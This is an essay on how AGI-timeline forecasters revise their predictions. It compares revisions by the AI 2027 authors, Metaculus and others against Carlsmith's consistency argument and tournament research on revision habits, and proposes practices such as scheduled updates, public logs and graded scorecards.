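In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Their probability of catastrophe should be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 42%. But GPT-6 seems remote, so they imagine that even a frighteningly capable version would only raise their probability to 20%, and they say 18%. When the model arrives, they jump to 50%. The jump may be entirely reasonable, but the earlier 18% was a mistake because it ignored a reaction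 they could have foreseen.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Those figures imply a risk of only about 8% if that AI does exist, and on reflection he expected he would be more frightened than that. He soon raised his 5% estimate to more than 10%.

His argument also implies that a rational forecaster can never think there is more than a $1/x$ chance that her probability will later be $x$ times as high. Neither Greenblatt's nor Lifland's revision comes close to breaking this rule. In August 2025, Greenblatt should have thought a rise from 15% to nearly 30% was at most about 50% likely. Lifland's percentiles from August 2026 imply roughly a 20% chance of an AC by the end of 2027. Three months later he thought a SAR, which is harder, would probably arrive by then,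 so his probability of an AC must have risen above 50%. In August he should have thought a rise that large was at most 40% likely.

A rational forecaster's estimate is unlikely to swing back and forth many times. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that such a forecaster should see less than a 0.5% chance of their estimate going from 20% to 30% and back ten times in a row.

Forecasters can also keep revising in the same direction without making a mistake. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers' risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they see no sign, in which case the risk rises to 10%. That rise is likely but small, and a jump to 50% would need some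 other explanation. Similarly, someone who thinks AI progress might stall should move their AGI forecast slightly earlier after each year without a stall.

Another commenter pointed out that investors seem to have revised their interest-rate forecasts in the same direction for years, and that rational people can do this while learning about a slow-moving trend. They can't know the trend in advance, so their errors look predictable only afterwards. This weakens Matthew Barnett's challenge to Ege Erdil that a forecaster whose dates keep getting earlier should "update all the way".

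Carlsmith also warns against small revisions made only to look consistent. If an old estimate was wrong, he thinks it is best to say "oops" and move to the right number. The mathematical tests can't show that such a correction was justified, because they apply to a whole series of forecasts, and a large revision looks the same in the data whether the old forecast or the new one was wrong.

### The revisions side by side

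The sizes in the table are changes in median dates for AGI unless the row names something else.

| Forecaster | When | Change | Stated cause | Nearest major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2018 to December 2022 | About 43 years earlier, in four revisions | Mostly none recorded | GPT-3, ChatGPT |
| Metaculus | August 2020 to October 2021 | 15 years later | None | GPT-3 |
| Metaculus | October 2021 to July 2022 | 11 years earlier | None | PaLM |
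| Lifland | July 2022 | 10 years earlier | His misses on MATH and MMLU | PaLM |
| Metaculus | July to September 2022 | 7 years later | None | None close |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AGI within 20 years: from 32% to about 50% | More thought, a new method, use of new systems | ChatGPT |
| Metaculus | September 2022 to March 2023 | 10 years earlier | None | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| Metaculus | March 2023 to February 2025 | 3 years earlier | None | o1, DeepSeek's R1 |
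| Lifland | January 2024 to April 2025 | 19 years earlier, in four revisions | Partly forgotten; later, his own model | GPT-4, o3 |
| Kokotajlo | February 2025 | 1 year later | Lifland and Jurkovic's argument | GPT-4.5 |
| Erdil | March and April 2025 | 8, then 10 years earlier | Revenue, then none given | GPT-4.5, o3 |
| Lifland | July 2025 | 2 years later | Model corrections, downlift | GPT-5, a month afterwards |
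| Kokotajlo | August 2025 | About 1.5 years later | Talk with Greenblatt | GPT-5 |
| Metaculus | February to October 2025 | 3 years later | None | GPT-5 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 and January 2026 | Half a year later each time | Slow progress, then a new model | Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 |
| Lifland | November 2025 | 2 years later | A new model | Gemini 3 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | METR's faster trend, new models | Claude Opus 4.6 |
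| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | Expected impact by 2040 up 0.2 levels | None | Mythos Preview |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | August 2026 | AC about half a year earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue | Claude Opus 5 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 to December 2026 | 3 years earlier, over four readings | None | Several |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | November 2026 | SAR moved into 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |

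The last column is weak evidence that releases caused the revisions. By 2025 a major model was coming out about every two months, so almost any date fell within a month or so of a release. The revisions also went in different directions, since GPT-5 coincided with later dates and Opus 4.6 with earlier ones. The AI Futures Project's history also lists Kokotajlo's median as 2027 in December 2022, November 2023, February 2024 and January 2025, even though GPT-4 and o1 came out in that period.

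Reversals are more informative. The Metaculus median changed direction at five of the nine readings in the table where it could have. From October 2021, it moved about 37 years in total, for a net change of 17 years. More frequent readings would give a different count, but overreaction or noise would produce roughly this pattern. Changes in who was forecasting could also produce it, even if no individual overreacted.

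Kokotajlo revised his timeline 11 times and changed direction only twice, once in 2025 and once in 2026. Lifland revised ten times and also changed direction twice, not counting a half-year shift in January 2026 that came from rounding. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance of so few reversals would be about 5% for Kokotajlo and 9% for Lifland. Long runs of revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster takes in new evidence gradually, but the two men influence each other, and some runs probably came from a single cause that they absorbed over several months. Erdil revised twice, both times to earlier dates. Samotsvety and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have each revised only once, so neither has had a chance to reverse.

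Fixes to forecasting models explain much of the change in the AI 2027 authors' timelines in 2025, but less of it in 2026. Lifland's median moved four years later in 2025, mostly because of corrections to his models and replacements for them. Both men say their largest revisions in 2026 came from METR's measurements and new AI models. This makes the swing look less like overreaction. If they had overreacted to disappointing news and then corrected themselves, news should have driven both halves of the swing, but for Lifland it mainly drove the second.

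The correction may have gone too far. The new model moved the forecast date for coding automation three to five years later, and within a year AI was speeding up progress faster than was plausible under that model.

### When the headline milestone changes

The AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone from the superhuman coder (SC) to the slightly easier AC in December 2025, and to the SAR in November 2026. In April 2025, Lifland's median for an SC was 2030. In August 2026, his median for an AC was January 2030. Because an AC is easier, his date for an SC had probably moved later, even though the second median is about the same as the first or slightly earlier. In the December 2025 model, an SC came about a year after an AC with his settings, though the team calculated the two dates slightly differently.

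Switching to the SAR had the opposite effect, hiding a change in Kokotajlo's forecast. Lifland and colleagues report that in August he had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027, so his date for the same milestone moved at least a year earlier. The headline forecasts hid this because the August one was for an AC, with a median of November 2027.

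Other groups' changes of definition are harder to correct for. Samotsvety switched from an economic definition of AGI to a Turing test, and nobody forecast both at once, so the effect of the new definition can't be separated from a change of mind. Erdil's successive definitions got harder to meet while his dates got earlier, so the table probably understates how far he moved.

### Overreaction, catching up or a faster world

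The best argument that the AI 2027 team overreacted is based on how it responds to new models. In the comments on the April 2026 update, a reader suggested that the forecasts were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models seemed and only slightly to the opinions of researchers at AI companies. The AI Futures Project replied that this was basically correct. Carlsmith's question here is whether the models were better than the team had expected or only more vivid. The team did say that coding agents had improved faster than it expected. But it never published how good it had expected the next model to be, so outsiders can't check how large the surprise was.

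Greenblatt discussed his own revision in the same comments. A reader calculated that, under METR's latest trend, AI would complete month-long tasks only about six months earlier than in Greenblatt's post on GPT-5, yet Greenblatt's median for fully automated AI research had moved about two years earlier. Greenblatt answered that he now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI and an earlier start to superexponential growth. On the reader's figures, about three-quarters of the shift came from Greenblatt's judgments about the future rather than the measured trend. He had also said his views lay between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but when he checked his numbers he found them close to Lifland's and wrote that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Changes of a few months in any of these forecasts may only reflect similar instability.

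Predictions with known outcomes better support the view that forecasters underreacted and then caught up. In 2022, superforecasters, AI experts and Lifland all made benchmark forecasts that were too low, and later forecasts were more often too low than too high. Greenblatt reported a similar error in Redwood Research's post on large software tasks. He had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long. He raised his estimates of both how far AI had come and how fast it was moving. Raising both was right if the gap had opened recently, but if it had existed for years without his noticing, he should have raised only his estimate of how far AI had come.

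The third possibility is that AI progress sped up, in which case forecasters could have been right to lengthen their timelines in 2025 and shorten them in 2026. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's AC median was just under four years away. At twice the pace, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic, the same progress would take just under two years and end in late 2027, close to his August median. Lifland expected an AC in early 2032, and doubling the pace would move that to early 2029. At 1.4 times the old pace, METR's figure when it included other companies' models, the dates would be late 2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland.

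These dates are rough and probably too early, because both men's models already assumed some acceleration. They suggest that a faster pace could explain most or all of the revision Kokotajlo had made by August. It explains less of Lifland's, because in November he expected a harder milestone more than a year before the date that a doubled pace implies. He also had to change his view of how much AI would speed up its own development.

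At least until August 2026, the AI 2027 authors' revisions look more like a mix of late catching up and faster progress than repeated overreaction. It is less clear whether the November revision was an overreaction. It was large, came five days after METR's report and relied heavily on evidence from one company, and Tadepalli subtitled his reply "people are updating too quickly". But the authors had given a speed-up like the one METR estimated less than a 4% chance, so if that estimate is right, a large revision was the correct response.

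Further revisions will help distinguish these explanations. If the authors overreacted in November, their probability of a SAR by the end of 2027 should fall again as more measurements come in, and by more than the passage of time would lower it. If they are still catching up, it should keep rising. If progress changed speed and they have now allowed for it correctly, the probability should rise and fall with no consistent trend, and their predictions for the next few months should come true about as often as they expect. A median can't distinguish the three cases, because it may move later in any of them simply as time passes.

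## What good revision practice looks like

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of how forecasters revise outside the laboratory. It analysed the forecasts of 515 people on 481 questions from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. All 515 belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament and whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The forecasters worked alone and could change a forecast at any time before the question closed.

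### Small, frequent revisions

Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions in half and tested whether revision habits in one half predicted accuracy in the other. The table gives the expected Brier score of an untrained forecaster with each habit. The study's scale runs from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% scores 0.5.

| Habit | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
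|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 (scores 0.39) | 1.7 (scores 0.36) | 2.8 (scores 0.33) |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points (0.33) | 20 points (0.36) | 31 points (0.39) |
| Share of forecasts that only repeat the last one | 1% (0.35) | 19% (0.36) | 37% (0.37) |

Small revisions and frequent revisions were both associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. The first forecasts of people who revised often were no better than anyone else's, but their final forecasts were much more accurate.

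Telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would probably make their forecasts worse. When researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones, which suggests that participants revised slightly too little.

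The movement test showed the opposite, that probabilities moved too much on average, mostly among people who made large revisions. Both results can be true, because someone who goes from 40% to 70% and then to 20% on an event that never happens has moved a lot but may still have stopped short of the 5% that the evidence justified.

About half the participants, chosen at random, took an hour of training, which improved accuracy by 8% to 10% and made revisions 12% smaller. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several sources. The researchers explained in Scientific American that it didn't explicitly tell anyone to revise in small steps.

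It is doubtful how far this applies to AGI, because half the tournament questions lasted less than 81 days. Atanasov and colleagues suggested using revising habits to judge forecasters whose questions resolve far in the future, since those habits are at least as stable as accuracy. But they warned that the results might not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials. AI news can be gradual, like the month-by-month rise in benchmark scores, or sudden, like METR's assessment of Anthropic, which arrived in a single day.

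The link between small steps and accuracy also varied by type of question. In 73% of the tournament's questions, timing mattered and the status quo held. On the rest, the link was a third as strong and could have been due to chance. A forecast of AGI by a given year looks like the first type until AGI arrives.

The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. Small revisions indicated skill in the tournament because the first forecasts were good, and nobody can yet show that a first AGI forecast is good. Someone who starts with a bad date and revises it in small steps will take longer to correct it.

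Even the sizes of revisions are hard to compare. Kokotajlo's probability of an Automated Coder by late 2029 rose by about 19 points in each of two revisions during 2026. The average revision in the tournament was 20 points, and its superforecasters averaged 11. But they revised about four times per question, often within three months, so he had more news to account for in each revision.

### When to revise and what to publish

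A fixed schedule stops forecasters from revising only when the news is exciting. It also lets readers distinguish a view that forecasters have reviewed and kept from one they haven't revisited, which readers can't do with Samotsvety's 2023 forecast. The drawbacks are that a schedule requires regular work and the figures go out of date between revisions.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates. The second-quarter update came out in mid-August because Lifland and colleagues were busy with other publications and changes to their model. The November update came five days after METR's assessment. A schedule would suit such cases better if it included an exception stated in advance. For example, a group could promise an extra notice whenever its probability for a fixed date moves by more than ten percentage points.

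The August update shows the benefit of publishing the whole distribution. Kokotajlo's and Halstead's medians for an Automated Coder were 14 months apart, and their 10% dates were the same. But Halstead's 90% date, January 2050, was almost 20 years later than Kokotajlo's. Halstead had deliberately widened his distribution because he thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident. He lowered it to 60%.

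Forecasters base tail figures like these on little more than a sense of how wrong the model might be, and publishing more numbers gives newspapers more figures to mix up. A reader of the AI Futures Project's clarification suggested using words such as "likely" only for set ranges of probability. That would help people who never look at the chart.

A public log of old numbers and definitions protects against faulty memory, including the forecaster's own. It works best if forecasters record their reasons at the time, since Lifland could no longer explain some of his largest revisions. A log takes little effort to keep, but it only helps if nobody edits the old entries.

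### Separating the causes

When forecasters revise a timeline, they should explain how much of the change came from new evidence, fixes to the model, a new definition and deference to other people. The August update did this well for one piece of evidence, a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research which suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than expected. Lifland responded by raising his setting for the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3, while Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher.

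The same update was less specific about a correction to the model. The model had assumed that current progress was as fast as it would have been with human researchers alone, which made the predicted dates too early once AI started to contribute noticeably. Correcting this should have moved the dates later, but the overall forecast moved slightly earlier. The update listed the correction among minor code changes and didn't state its effect in months, so readers can't tell how much of the other changes it offset.

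When forecasters split a revision into parts, the size of each part can depend on the order of the calculation. In April, for example, Kokotajlo lowered his estimates of both the doubling time of METR's time horizon and the horizon an Automated Coder needs. The lower requirement accounts for six months of the revision if the faster doubling time is applied first, and nine months if it is applied second. The total is the same either way, so forecasters only need to state the order they used.

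### Saying beforehand what would change the forecast

Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without giving intermediate predictions, so a Redwood Research post described what progress through 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to be likely. The post put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%.

Forecasters can also commit to the size of a move. Suppose an observation has probability $q$, and the forecast will be $p_1$ if it happens and $p_0$ if it doesn't. Today's forecast should then be

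$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

If the forecaster publishes these numbers, readers can later compare the actual revision with the promised one to judge whether it was an overreaction.

In August, before anyone knew METR's result, the AI Futures Project could have filtered the model's simulations as it did in November, but for several possible speed-ups. That would have shown how far the dates should move for each one. The group would also have seen how extreme the model's output was for a speed-up of 1.7 while there was still time to look for the reason.

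The drawback of promising a revision in advance is that news rarely arrives in the expected form, as with METR's heavily redacted report. A promised revision is best treated as a default that the forecaster can depart from with an explanation.

### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions graded by 2026, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

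State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives a one-line reason for every verdict, so outsiders can check the grading. Some of the verdicts are generous. For example, one 2021 prediction was that small models would match the record on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. The record was 90.88%, set by a model with 2.44 billion parameters. State of AI Report lists the prediction as a hit because a Google model scored 89.53% with 475 million parameters, about a fifth as many.

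Another prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major American chart or a Spotify list of the year's hits. The State of AI Report graded this a hit, citing a song from before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany. A third prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The next edition broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds" and graded it a hit, although the report says it never edits the original wording. Yet a prediction of at least five new quantum computing start-ups was graded only a partial hit because there were about four.

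Regrading the three generous hits as partial would lower the strict hit rate from 48% to 43%. That isn't a huge change, but clear rules would have prevented the argument. They would also have settled when to grade a prediction. The 2026 edition gave a partial hit to a prediction that opposition to data centers would sway that year's elections, but it should have left the prediction open because the elections hadn't happened yet.

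The number of categories also matters. Daniel Miessler's *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* originally used ten grades, but readers noticed that seven were versions of being right, and it now uses five. A group that fixes its categories and metrics in advance may have to keep a poor choice. The AI Futures Project, for example, came to regret its measure of public attention to AI. In such cases, a grader can report the grade from the original method beside the grade from an improved one.

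The State of AI Report's best practice is explaining its misses, which it found were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. That was a miss in 2019, but chips were central to US export controls by 2022. Giving probabilities for one, three and five years would have distinguished predictions that were only too early from those that were wrong altogether.

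State of AI Report also publishes longer post-mortems. *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* examines a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would decline. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to about $3 billion, because investors didn't wait for evidence that customers wanted the robots. *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* concludes that AI running on personal devices did gain momentum, but Apple's research didn't drive it.

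Of the nine predictions still open, "AGI 2027" most needs a grading rule. That is its full text, with no definition or probability, and the State of AI Report plans to assess it in 2027, possibly before the year ends.

### An outside grader: "Situational Awareness"

Having someone else grade the predictions removes the most obvious conflict of interest. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Edison (2026) graded eight of the essay's predictions in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, finding three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Edison also wrote down what would change a verdict.

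| Prediction | Verdict, June 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track | Wrong if, by the end of 2026, AI can't finish most entry-level tasks without a person cleaning up |
| Computing power and algorithms keep improving at the recent pace | On track | Wrong if the next generation of models falls more than a factor of ten below the trend, or a major company gives up on scaling |
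| Open-source AI fades | Wrong | Open if it falls about 18 months behind for two generations, or if it depends on copying leading models and companies block that |
| AGI by 2027 | Open | Wrong if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028 |

Edison promised conditions for every verdict but gave them for only these four. The AGI condition also needs a definition of "meaningful", which Edison invited readers to suggest and promised to settle before the deadline. The first condition sets a higher bar than the evidence behind its verdict, which was mainly benchmark scores. That condition is due at the end of December, and in Epoch's November test none of six leading models met the standard for an employee.

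An outside grader still has to choose what to include. Edison left revenue out of the count and presented this as a guard against generous grading. Leaving it out made the grading more generous, because revenue was well behind the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year and would have been a second clear miss.

Readers argued most about open-source AI. One objected that open models were far behind and that investors clearly believed in the leading companies' advantage. Edison replied that a lead of three to six months was the opposite of open-source AI fading, but admitted that the margin wasn't huge. Jamie Harris, who had graded the essay earlier in *How did Leopold do?*, added a section on China after a reader said that the evaluation underemphasised it. Readers can make such corrections when grading is public, regardless of who does the grading.

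Outside graders can also be less careful than the forecaster. Edison disclosed that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the scorecard's text. The scorecard's comparison of timelines gives the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers as 2040, but the correct figure is 2047. It also repeats the recalculated 28% for Samotsvety.

Outside checks of code have a better record. titotal's critique found an error in the *AI 2027* team's model, but only after the forecast had spread widely. Checking before publication takes time, and the November update was published without such a check to save time, with a warning about possible mistakes. When a forecast is urgent, the notice can at least list the parts that nobody outside the group has checked.

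### Objections to keeping score

Easy predictions can inflate a forecaster's hit rate. The State of AI Report says a coin flip is the wrong comparison for its record because most of its predictions concern unlikely events, but at least five of the 69 were that little would change. One was that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, when Waymo drove 1.45 million. Of those five, four were hits and one was a partial hit, while the remaining 64 had a hit rate of 45%.

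It is hard to judge how difficult a prediction was without a stated probability. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the State of AI Report's 2025 predictions "mostly seem like matters of course", but only two of the ten became hits. If the report had given each prediction a probability, readers could compare its score with that of a simple rule such as "nothing changes".

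In the tournament, forecasters who revised often had less excess movement than those who revised rarely, though the benefit of extra revisions seemed to shrink among superforecasters, who already revised often. People also worry that frequent updates add noise, which is reasonable given that Greenblatt's views changed while he was answering comments. A group can avoid publishing noise by reporting any change smaller than, say, three points as "no change".

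A third concern is that a public log makes forecasters cling to their old numbers. The January 2026 headlines show that changing a date in public can be embarrassing. There is little direct evidence that logs have this effect, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their published dates by years. Forecasters would reduce the risk by writing down their new forecast before opening the log.

### A worked revision notice

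Every number in this example is invented. The milestone is an AI that can do the work of a freelance programmer.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and schedule | 15 January 2027, on schedule; previous notice 15 October 2026; next 15 April 2027 |
| Milestone, version 2 | One AI system completes 90 of 100 randomly chosen two-week programming jobs, and the clients accept the work unchanged (version 1 required 80) |
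| Condition | No government or company deliberately slows AI down |
| Previous forecast | 10% by March 2028, 50% by June 2031, 90% by 2050 |
| New forecast | 10% by December 2027, 50% by September 2030, 90% by 2048 |
| Probability by the end of 2030 | Was 46%, now 52% |
| Observation named last time | A 25% chance that AI would complete 30 of the 100 jobs by 31 December. If it did, the forecast would rise to 58%; if not, it would fall to 42% |
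| Result | 33 jobs completed |
| Change from evidence | +12 points, as promised |
| Change from model repair | −5 points; an outside checker found that the code counted some jobs twice |
| Change from the new definition | −4 points |
| Change from deference | +3 points; a forecaster we trust is at 65% |
| Observation for next time | A 30% chance that AI completes 45 jobs by 31 March. If it does, the forecast rises to 66%; if not, it falls to 46% |
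| Grading | Someone outside the group counts the accepted jobs; disputed jobs count as failures; nobody changes these rules before 31 March |
| Not yet checked | The growth rate assumed for computing power after 2029 |

Taken in the order listed, the four changes add up to 6 points and move the forecast from 46% to 52%. The evidence moved it by 12 points, but the repair and the stricter definition hid most of that, so a reader who saw only the totals would think the group had barely reacted to the test. The promised moves pass the consistency check, since $0.25 \times 58 + 0.75 \times 42 = 46$ and $0.3 \times 66 + 0.7 \times 46 = 52$. If AI completes 45 jobs by the end of March and the group then jumps to 80%, it will have to explain the extra 14 points.
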